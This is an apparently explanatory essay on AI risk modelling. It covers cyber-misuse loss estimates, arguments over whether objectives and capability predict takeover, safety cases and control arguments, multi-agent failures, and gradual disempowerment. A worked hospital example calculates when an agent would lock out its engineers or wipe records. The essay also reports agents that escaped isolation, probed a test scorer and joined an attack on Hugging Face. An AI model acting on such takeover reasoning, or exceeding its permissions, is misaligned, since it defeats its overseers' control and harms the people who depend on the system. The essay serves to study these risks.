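In SaferAI's scenario-based estimation, the modeller takes one kind of attack at a time and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does, first without AI and then with AI. The result is an expected loss per year with a range of uncertainty. A company could use this method to find the step in the attack where a safeguard would help most.

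Jackson and others proposed Bayesian threshold-setting, which estimates the probability that AI-enabled cyber risk has crossed a threshold set in advance. It uses a network of broader variables, including the strength of defences, instead of the details of particular attacks. Crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI also draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two proposals differ more in purpose than in mathematics.

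Any list of scenarios is incomplete, so its total is usually a lower bound on the risk. That is good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but not for declaring a system safe. If a regulator will tolerate a 1% risk and the scenarios add up to 0.6%, the system may still exceed the limit through scenarios nobody modelled. Showing that the risk is below a threshold requires a cautious upper estimate, which is much harder to produce. The threshold network does not require listing every attack, but experts still have to estimate its probabilities with little data.

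AI modellers cannot check either proposal against a record of AI catastrophes, the way insurers can check a flood model against past floods. They can only run partial tests, such as changing each input to see whether the conclusion still holds. A model that passes these tests is more coherent but may still be inaccurate.

Participants in the workshop behind the paper favoured running several models and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which would be enough for some decisions. Weather forecasters go further and average their models, giving more weight to those with better records, but AI risk models have no records on which to base such weights. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence if they rely on the same few experts and tests, since they would share mistakes.

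### A worked model of cyber risk

SaferAI has applied the scenario-based method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly loss from each as

number of attackers · attempts per attacker · chance of success · damage per success.

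The attackers' objectives mainly affect how many of them attack and how often. The AI's capability can change all four terms. The risk model omits the developer's safeguards because it assumes that attackers have bypassed them or have modified a freely available AI model.

The researchers first estimated each term for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and having an expert review each scenario. The data are poor because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The researchers then accounted for AI using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. For a given task, an estimator judges how each term would change if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing require a good deal of extrapolation.

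The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. This took so much work that they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, prompted to answer as five different security experts. One human specialist checked its figures for implausible values.

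An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success at the step before. When either of two methods would complete a step, the model combines their probabilities with the formula for overlapping pathways, assuming the methods are independent. The benchmark score affects the probabilities of many steps, much like the hurried upgrade in the hospital example, so a stronger AI can make several steps easier at once.

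To get a range for the total, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every term from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. All the values in a round come from one expert because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage. Mixing experts within a round would let high and low opinions cancel out and make the range too narrow.

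With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model had reasoned that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from the shape of its estimates. For quantities such as damage, the researchers computed the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

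average = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the estimate of damage without AI runs from 1 to 30, with 2 as the most likely value. The average is 6.5. If the estimate with AI has the same lowest and most likely values but a highest value of only 5, the average drops to 2.3. The expected loss falls by nearly two thirds, even though the most likely damage is unchanged. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages in this way.

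The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between the language model's estimates and those of human experts. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's figures were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the terms compounds such differences. For example, halving three of the four terms cuts the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were therefore much larger, in places more than ten times the model's. The human experts also disagreed more among themselves, and their average lay above the middle half of their estimates because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

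It is unclear which set of estimates is better. The experts gave some odd estimates. One expert's figure was a third of the value without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The language model sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the tool that estimates the danger of AI models is itself an AI model and may become better at recognising when its answers will affect how people judge such systems.

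Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but the comparisons between terms may be more useful. They divided each increase in risk among the four terms by taking logarithms, as with the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, and found that no single term was the main driver in every scenario. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly improved their chances or increased the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. These comparisons rest mainly on the language model's estimates, and they describe AI from well before OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The risk model has a setting for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, at which the estimated losses are higher still, but it cannot distinguish between systems beyond that point.

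## Whether objectives and capabilities are enough to predict the outcome

Some of the best-known arguments about superintelligence use only two factors, the system's objective and its capability, whereas Murray and colleagues needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert to model one kind of ransomware attack. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that superintelligent AI would almost inevitably come into conflict with people and would win as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Permissions and backups play almost no part in their argument.

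Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar pair of factors. According to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), it divides ways of controlling a superintelligence into "capability control", which limits what the system can do, and "motivation selection", which gives it goals that suit people. But capability control includes both running the system on inferior hardware, which makes it less capable, and confining it to a box, which changes its surroundings. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy has separate sections on controlling a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. Anyone who predicts the outcome from objectives and capabilities alone has to explain why circumstances would stop mattering.

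### The argument made precise

Let c be a system's capability and e its deployment context. Together they fix the set of outcomes the system can reach, R(c, e). The system's objective gives each outcome o a value U(o), and the system brings about the one it values most:

outcome = the o in R(c, e) with the highest U(o).

A weak system can reach few outcomes unless people give it access. A stronger system can find passwords, persuade staff and build its own tools, so the context rules out fewer outcomes. If capability keeps growing, R(c, e) eventually contains everything physically feasible, whatever the context. The outcome then depends only on the objective and physical limits.

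The context no longer affects the result once the system can reach its most preferred outcome in every context people might put it in. The system does not need to be able to reach every other outcome, because restrictions on those make no difference.

Suppose the hospital agent's objective is to finish every update on time, and it can end up in one of three situations:

- It waits for an engineer whenever an update fails, so some updates are late. It values this at 5.
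- It resets the databases itself, so fewer updates are late but the hospitals lose records. It values this at 7.
- It locks the engineers out of the system, so nobody can delay an update again. It values this at 10.

| | Tight permissions | Loose permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak agent | Can only wait, so it waits (5) | Can wait or reset, so it resets (7) |
| Much stronger agent | Can do all three, so it locks the engineers out (10) | Can do all three, so it locks the engineers out (10) |

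The weak agent's objective and capability are not enough to predict whether the hospitals will lose their records, because that also depends on its permissions. For the much stronger agent, permissions make no difference to the outcome.

The example also suggests why success with weak systems may be misleading. Staff who had watched only the weak agent under tight permissions would have seen it wait every time and might think it respected their authority. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough attempts, but that a failure with a superintelligence might leave no chance for another.

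Adler also points out that the book's argument depends on someone building superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, writes in *The Problem* that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Until someone builds such AI, the first row of the table applies, and in that row the permissions decide the outcome.

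### Testing the assumptions

The much stronger agent succeeds partly because nobody in the example can stop it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* explicitly assumes this, saying that an agent with a decisive cognitive and strategic edge can make formal checks practically irrelevant. But whether an agent has an edge depends on its surroundings as well as its own abilities. The same agent might defeat a hospital's defences this year and fail in five years, when the defenders have better AI. If "capability" means a lead over everyone else, it already includes facts about the context.

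Sienicki and Sienicki write this comparison as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control is society's combined capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. If capability rises from 10 to 14 on some scale while control rises from 12 to 15, the gap widens from −2 to −1, but control is still ahead. They add that much more limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

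A system would also need a way to gain its lead. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model in which an AI must invest resources to become powerful enough to take more. It has to take from weaker people before it can challenge stronger ones. An AI that already ran a company's bank accounts would start well ahead of an equally capable one with no money. The stronger people might also notice what the AI was doing in time to respond.

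Under the formula, the system also pursues one objective consistently. The *Hot Mess* experiments give reason to doubt this for current models, whose failures became less consistent as they spent longer on a task. However, companies want agents that reliably finish long tasks, and training for that could make future systems more consistent. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. If the strong hospital agent were satisfied with any outcome worth at least 7, it could stop at resetting databases when its permissions allowed that. Under tight permissions, it would have to break a restriction for either acceptable outcome, and it might then lock the engineers out.

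Another assumption is that the context does not shape the objective. It often does, since developers choose the training tasks and users give instructions, which changed the models' measured propensities in experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. The argument still holds if the context affects the outcome only by changing the objective, because anyone who knows the resulting objective does not need to know where it came from. In practice, though, a modeller has only an estimate of the objective from tests, and information about how people trained and used the system could improve that estimate. True objectives and capabilities might therefore be enough to predict the outcome even if the measured ones are not.

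The argument also requires that restrictions fail to stop the system from achieving its objectives. Restrictions can fail long before AI reaches superintelligence. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that investigators estimated that about 700 AI agents took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But some attempts to get past restrictions fail, and a system that might fail risks a loss by trying.

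Suppose the strong hospital agent succeeds with probability p if it tries to lock the engineers out. Success is worth 10 to the agent. If it fails, the engineers shut it down, which it values at 0, so the expected value of trying is 10p. Under tight permissions, the agent can get 5 without risk by waiting, so it tries only if p is above 50%. Under loose permissions, it can get 7 without risk by resetting the databases, so it tries only if p is above 70%.

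| Chance of success | Tight permissions | Loose permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Waits | Resets the databases |
| 60% | Tries to lock the engineers out | Resets the databases |
| 80% | Tries to lock the engineers out | Tries to lock the engineers out |

If its chance of success is 60%, the agent tries to take control only under tight permissions, because it has less to lose under them. This is a poor reason to loosen the permissions, since the agent would then wipe the records. Tight permissions would usually make success less likely too, and if they lowered the chance from 60% to 40%, the agent would wait. If the chance is above 70% under both sets of permissions, the context no longer affects what the agent attempts, but it can still affect whether the attempt succeeds.

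Finally, nobody knows which objective a future system will have, so the argument predicts catastrophe only if nearly all the likely objectives lead to it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two possible routes to catastrophe, in which superhuman AI either destroys humanity quickly or gradually gains control by accumulating power and resources. Suppose 100 objectives are equally likely given what testers have seen. If the system's preferred outcome ends human control under 90 of them and kills everyone under 30, the model predicts a 90% chance of loss of control and a 30% chance of extinction. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting different objectives to have the same result, so Gallow's doubts about it apply here too.

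The outcome may depend on the objectives of the people using the system rather than the system's own. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control. If people used an obedient superintelligence to build a weapon, their objectives would determine the outcome. A defender of the two-factor model could include the objectives of everyone with access to the system, but who has access is part of the deployment context, which the model omits.

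### Does capability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object that capability is not the same as power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but much more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

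Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They divide the route to loss of control into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to align systems they expect to become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In the notation above, they deny that R(c, e) must keep expanding until the context no longer matters.

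Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is how organisations adopt technology. They argue that an AI system has to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor would also use established engineering methods, such as minimal permissions, automatic circuit breakers and reversible actions. They have less faith in requiring human approval for every action, because reviewers tend to approve actions without checking them, or the organisation loses to less cautious competitors.

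They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have AI tools. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount one well-known set of persuasion tests because the participants had little at stake. Some lost nothing by being persuaded, and others gave a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity voluntarily.

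The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that control without alignment is valuable while AI is close to human level but will not keep working as AI improves. It compares a much more capable AI to a foreign intelligence service. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence service can tamper with a phone or recruit an employee. Governments facing such opponents must therefore also ensure that their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

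The group also thinks that replacing "intelligence" with "power" obscures the issue. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though people can argue about whether a long, thin snake is. Similarly, a large enough difference in intelligence would be obvious and would help predict what happens, even though it may be hard to rank two clever people. This is a fair answer to the complaint that intelligence is hard to define, but it does not show how much access a very intelligent system could obtain.

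The two sides also disagree about how carefully people grant access. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that surveys of doctors often include mundane uses such as transcribing notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up only one percentage point from the year before. Both figures are now old, and neither measures how much authority the doctors gave the AI. A hospital where every doctor consults a chatbot may be less likely to lose its records than one where a single AI agent can delete storage.

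The *Guide* also discusses AI that improves its own design, which the AI Futures Project considers the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such improvement would not overcome limits outside the system, such as regulation and slow institutions. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to influence those institutions, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a May 2025 debate in which Kapoor expected people to have an important role in monitoring AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought that role would be brief, because AI would soon be better at it.

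Other critics accept that people grant power to AI but doubt that this makes it safe. *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) quotes Anthony Aguirre's argument that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will increasingly absorb power instead of giving it to its users. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre says that companies and nations are racing to build superhuman AI because they equate intelligence with power and each expects to hold that power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects voluntary grants of power to lead to gradual disempowerment. People might be unable to take back the power they have granted, even if each grant followed a long record of good work.

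Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system's power can be limited without reducing its capability, as when the hospital group removes the agent's access to storage. But systems can also find power that people did not grant them, as the PocketOS agent did. The argument about adoption is also strongest for systems whose faults appear early. An agent with the ranking in the example would pass every trial in which waiting was its best option. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem, and they note that testers can examine a system's internals and use AI to help. But trials can themselves be dangerous, as AISI's cybersecurity exercise illustrates.

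The dispute is therefore largely about how much access a system can obtain beyond what people give it, and how fast that access grows with capability. A modeller can try to estimate this. The hospital agent's permissions belong in the model if the agent gets past its restrictions in 1% of serious attempts, but they add little to the prediction if it succeeds in 99% of attempts under any realistic arrangement.

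### Safety cases that rely on one missing factor

It can be easier to show that a system will not cause a harm than to predict what it will do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes four types of argument that developers could use. They relate to the factors in a risk model as follows:

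| Argument | Claim | Factor it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The systems cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Capability |
| Control | The systems cannot cause a catastrophe given the control measures | Deployment context |
| Trustworthiness | The systems behave desirably although they could cause substantial harm | Objectives and propensities |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers assert that the systems are safe | None directly; the advisers judge the whole case |

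Suppose a factor N is necessary for a harm Y. Then

P(Y | N is absent) = 0,

whatever the other factors are. Predicting whether the hospital agent will wipe the records may require information about its habits, its skill, its permissions and the engineer who reviews its work. Showing that it cannot wipe them requires only proof that it has no way to reach them. Someone can therefore reject the claim that objectives and capabilities predict the outcome, yet accept a safety case that relies on just one factor.

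The proof covers only the pathways that need the missing factor. Suppose the hospital group has a 3% chance of a long outage each year. Of this, 2 percentage points come from the agent wiping the records directly, 0.6 from an engineer following its bad advice, and 0.4 from ransomware and fires. Removing the agent's access eliminates only the risk of direct wiping, which leaves a 1% chance of an outage. If there is a 5% chance that the agent still has a route to the records, 0.1 of the 2 points remains, for a total of 1.1%.

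Arguments about a system's objectives do not rule out misuse either. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email without any information about whether the user wants it for marketing or phishing. Each request in the attack may look innocent, because the attacker combines the results outside the model. A safety case for this kind of misuse would have to cover defences outside the model, such as email filters and browser warnings.

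Some of these arguments also get weaker as AI improves. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that inability and control arguments require the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. A control argument assumes that a red team, people who play the attacker, can find strategies at least as good as any the system could use. This assumption becomes hard to defend once the system is about as capable as human experts. The paper concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to rely on trustworthiness.

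This agrees with part of the two-factor argument, since the objective matters more as capability grows. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* defines trustworthiness as reliably behaving as intended under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case. If the hospital group moves the agent to a new job with different pressures, the evidence that it behaves well may no longer apply. So even a safety case about objectives has to describe the deployment conditions.

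### The practical case for a small model

A developer may have good reasons to use only two or three factors even if they are not enough to predict the outcome. Testers can give every model the same capability tasks, so regulators can compare the results. A company can make one team responsible for a threshold and check whether the team does its job. It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for society's ability to recover from a disaster.

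A risk model with fewer factors can also make better predictions when data are scarce. Suppose an extra factor would raise the true risk from 1% to at most 2%, but experts' estimates of its effect are often off by ten times. Including it would probably make the forecast worse, even though it affects the risk.

People risk managing only what they measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to test, the less likely it is to resemble the complex work professionals do. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which was poor evidence that it could practise law. Similarly, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they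 suspect an infection. The tests therefore gave the tool information that it would not have when doctors needed a warning.

People who use a small risk model can also overlook the best safeguard. Suppose the hospital group's long outages occur when the agent wipes the live records and the backup then fails, which it does 10% of the time. The supplier could halve the number of these outages by halving the agent's error rate, but the group could prevent 90% of them by improving the backup so that it fails only 1% of the time. If the board sees only the agent's test scores, it will probably pay the supplier to improve the agent, and nobody may be responsible for testing the backup.

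The group can limit this problem by checking how much a plausible change in each omitted factor would alter the estimate. A factor that alters the estimate a lot belongs in the model, even if its value is known only as a rough range. A developer that sells the agent to thousands of hospitals cannot inspect every backup, but it can state that its safety case assumes a separate backup and require each customer to name the person who tests it.

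## Causes that lie outside a single AI system

Most risk models describe one AI system and its surroundings, but some harm comes from incentives, competition, many systems acting together, or a society too fragile to absorb a shock. A developer can address some of these causes, for example by requiring a hospital group to test its backup, but it cannot make competing developers more careful or control other companies' agents. Defenders of the simpler models reply that any such cause must act through the system's objectives, its capabilities, physical limits or its deployment context, so a modeller who knows those four has already counted it. This argument is more convincing for some causes than for others.

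### Incentives

People often sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who misused it. They add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology and people's incentives change each other.

One example is a fatal crash in 2018, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. Nobody wanted to hurt anyone, and the software had no harmful goal, but the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new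 chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

A risk model with the usual four factors could have included this cause by listing the disabled brake as a missing safeguard. Learning about the chief executive's plans would not then have changed the estimated chance of a crash on the next trip. But the incentives matter for choosing a remedy, because if Uber had only replaced the engineers, the new ones would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the risk stays about the same when one person behaves differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

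Their nuclear example is harder to fit into the four factors. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the other might feel it had to strike first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. A modeller could record this as a high capability for tracking submarines, but the pressure to strike comes from what the threatened state believes, and it would be just as strong if that state wrongly believed its submarines were being tracked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

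"Structural risk" works less well as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a category for risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. The Uber crash had structural causes, but the engineers chose to switch off the brake. A modeller can avoid arguing over labels by treating incentives as a possible cause of any harm.

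### Competition and safeguards

Competition can also change a developer's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if its protections were not ready in time. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Under the old promise, a pause depended on Anthropic's own models and protections, but under the new policy it also depends on how close its competitors are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the protections are not ready in time and a 40% chance that Anthropic has a significant lead. If the two are independent, there is an 18% chance that Anthropic continues without adequate protections. They are probably not independent, because a company with a rival close behind has less time to prepare. If the chance that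 the protections are not ready is 40% when Anthropic has no significant lead, the chance that it continues without them rises to 24%.

Anthropic's defence is that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, which is itself a structural argument. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 9.6%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls to 7.8%. If its customers then move to a less careful rival and double that rival's risk to 4%, the combined risk returns to about 9.6%. The argument is coherent, but it depends on how customers and rivals would respond, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

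In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat races between developers as making every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. This supports the view that competition affects risk through the usual factors. An assessor can inspect Anthropic's safeguards today without knowing why they are strong or weak, but needs to know why to predict next year's safeguards, and how close the nearest rival is may be one of the best clues.

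### Many agents at once

Companies mostly test AI agents one at a time, although many agents will work alongside others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperation would leave everyone better off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

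Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on US driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Another model described each scene to both. Either rule works well when all drivers share it, but the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training.

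The experiment was small, used old models and deliberately gave the drivers opposite rules. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because agents can have incentives for both. Aligning each agent with its user does not prevent conflict, since agents that serve different users perfectly can still conflict with each other.

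They also list seven conditions that make group failures more likely. The hospital cases in this table are illustrations.

| Risk factor | What happens | In the hospital group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Agents lack information that others have, or deceive each other | The maintenance agent does not know that another agent is copying the records |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through the whole group | One false fault report misleads every agent that relies on it |
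| Selection pressures | Training and buyers favour agents with bad habits | Hospitals keep choosing the agent that closes tickets fastest |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two agents keep reversing each other's settings |
| Lack of commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises | Two suppliers' agents each wait for the other to unlock a file |
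| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new abilities or goals | One agent finds a password and another has the access to use it |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | An intruder takes over one agent and reaches the rest through it |

Some of the evidence comes from software much simpler than language models. Hammond and colleagues cite pricing algorithms in the German petrol market as a case of collusion. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour, as a case of destabilising dynamics.

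### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger example followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI worked out that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out.

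METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

A risk model of a single agent could have predicted parts of this. Testers already knew that some models look for ways to exploit a scoring system, as METR had seen with GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the agents' interest in the scorer was a foreseeable propensity. The test existed because the agents might have serious hacking skills. An attack on a website needs no special materials, so it was physically feasible. The deployment context was the most important factor, but anyone who relied on the official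 description, which said the agents were isolated, would have recorded it wrongly.

Even a correct account of one agent would not have been enough to predict how much the group could do. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.1%. If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the group is almost certain to make all three. The agents' objectives and individual skills are the same in both cases. Real copies of a model would benefit less from sharing, because they tend to get stuck in the same places.

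The message board was an affordance, so the four factors can cover it as part of the deployment context. If OpenAI had tested whether the agents could reach each other, it might have found the board in time. But listing the board among an agent's affordances does little to show how large the danger is, because that depends on what the other agents post, which depends on what they have read. To estimate the danger, the modeller has to model the whole group.

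### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but they have much more leverage while the institutions depend on them.

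In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that replaced them with AI. Wages would no longer be people's main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence it. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would speed up the shift to AI.

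This could look like prosperity for a long time. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise by two thirds, but workers' share of total spending power falls to a sixth of what it was, unless they also own capital or receive state payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse: AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford to live.

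No AI system in this account needs to seek power or disobey its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough. Someone assessing the risks of any one system, such as an accounting program that replaces four clerks, would find nothing wrong with it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account is too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. In the account, feedback only makes matters worse, and nobody mounts effective opposition. Jedlička thinks people who saw their influence shrinking would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, so the process might stop, reverse or turn into open conflict.

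Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that people would be trying to protect their economic power with political and cultural power that was shrinking too. A simple model, which neither paper uses, makes the disagreement clearer. Let h be people's share of influence over major institutions, from 0 to 1. Suppose competition removes a fraction p of it each year, while resistance wins back a fraction r of what people have lost:

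change in h = −p · h + r · (1 − h).

Influence then settles at r/(p + r). If people need influence in order to resist, the second term also has to be multiplied by h:

change in h = −p · h + r · h · (1 − h).

Influence now settles at 1 − p/r if p is smaller than r, and otherwise falls towards zero. With r at 10%, the results are:

| Influence that competition removes each year | Final influence if resistance does not depend on influence | Final influence if it does |
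| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 77% | 70% |
| 12% | 45% | 0% |

The two versions hardly differ under weak pressure, and Jedlička is right that people then keep most of their influence. If the pressure is strong, the outcome depends on whether people can still resist after losing much of their power. Jedlička supports the case for resistance with historical comparisons but describes them as mainly heuristic, so a modeller cannot use them to determine how large r is.

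Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. The mechanism resembles a bank run, in which customers ruin a healthy bank because they believe it is about to fail. A risk model that starts from an AI system's capabilities would leave this out, since the break can happen without the system existing.

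### Fragile societies

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an ordinary shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Most writers on existential risk instead have in mind a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

Kasirzadeh divides this process into four stages. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected institutions, grows as its effects reinforce each other, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. A scenario set in 2040 includes three problems, none of which would end civilisation alone: people can no longer tell real evidence from fake, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

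Jedlička makes the same objection here, that nobody in the scenario offers meaningful opposition. This is only partly fair, because in one of Kasirzadeh's feedback loops citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. The criticism still holds to the extent that resistance doesn't succeed in any of the loops.

In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a society's weakness matters as much as the shock that finally breaks it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) make a similar point about existential risk in general in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. Researchers usually look for a single starting event, or hazard, and a direct path from it to extinction. Liu and colleagues want them to consider the hazard together with vulnerability, meaning weaknesses that let an event do serious harm, and exposure, meaning how much is in the event's path.

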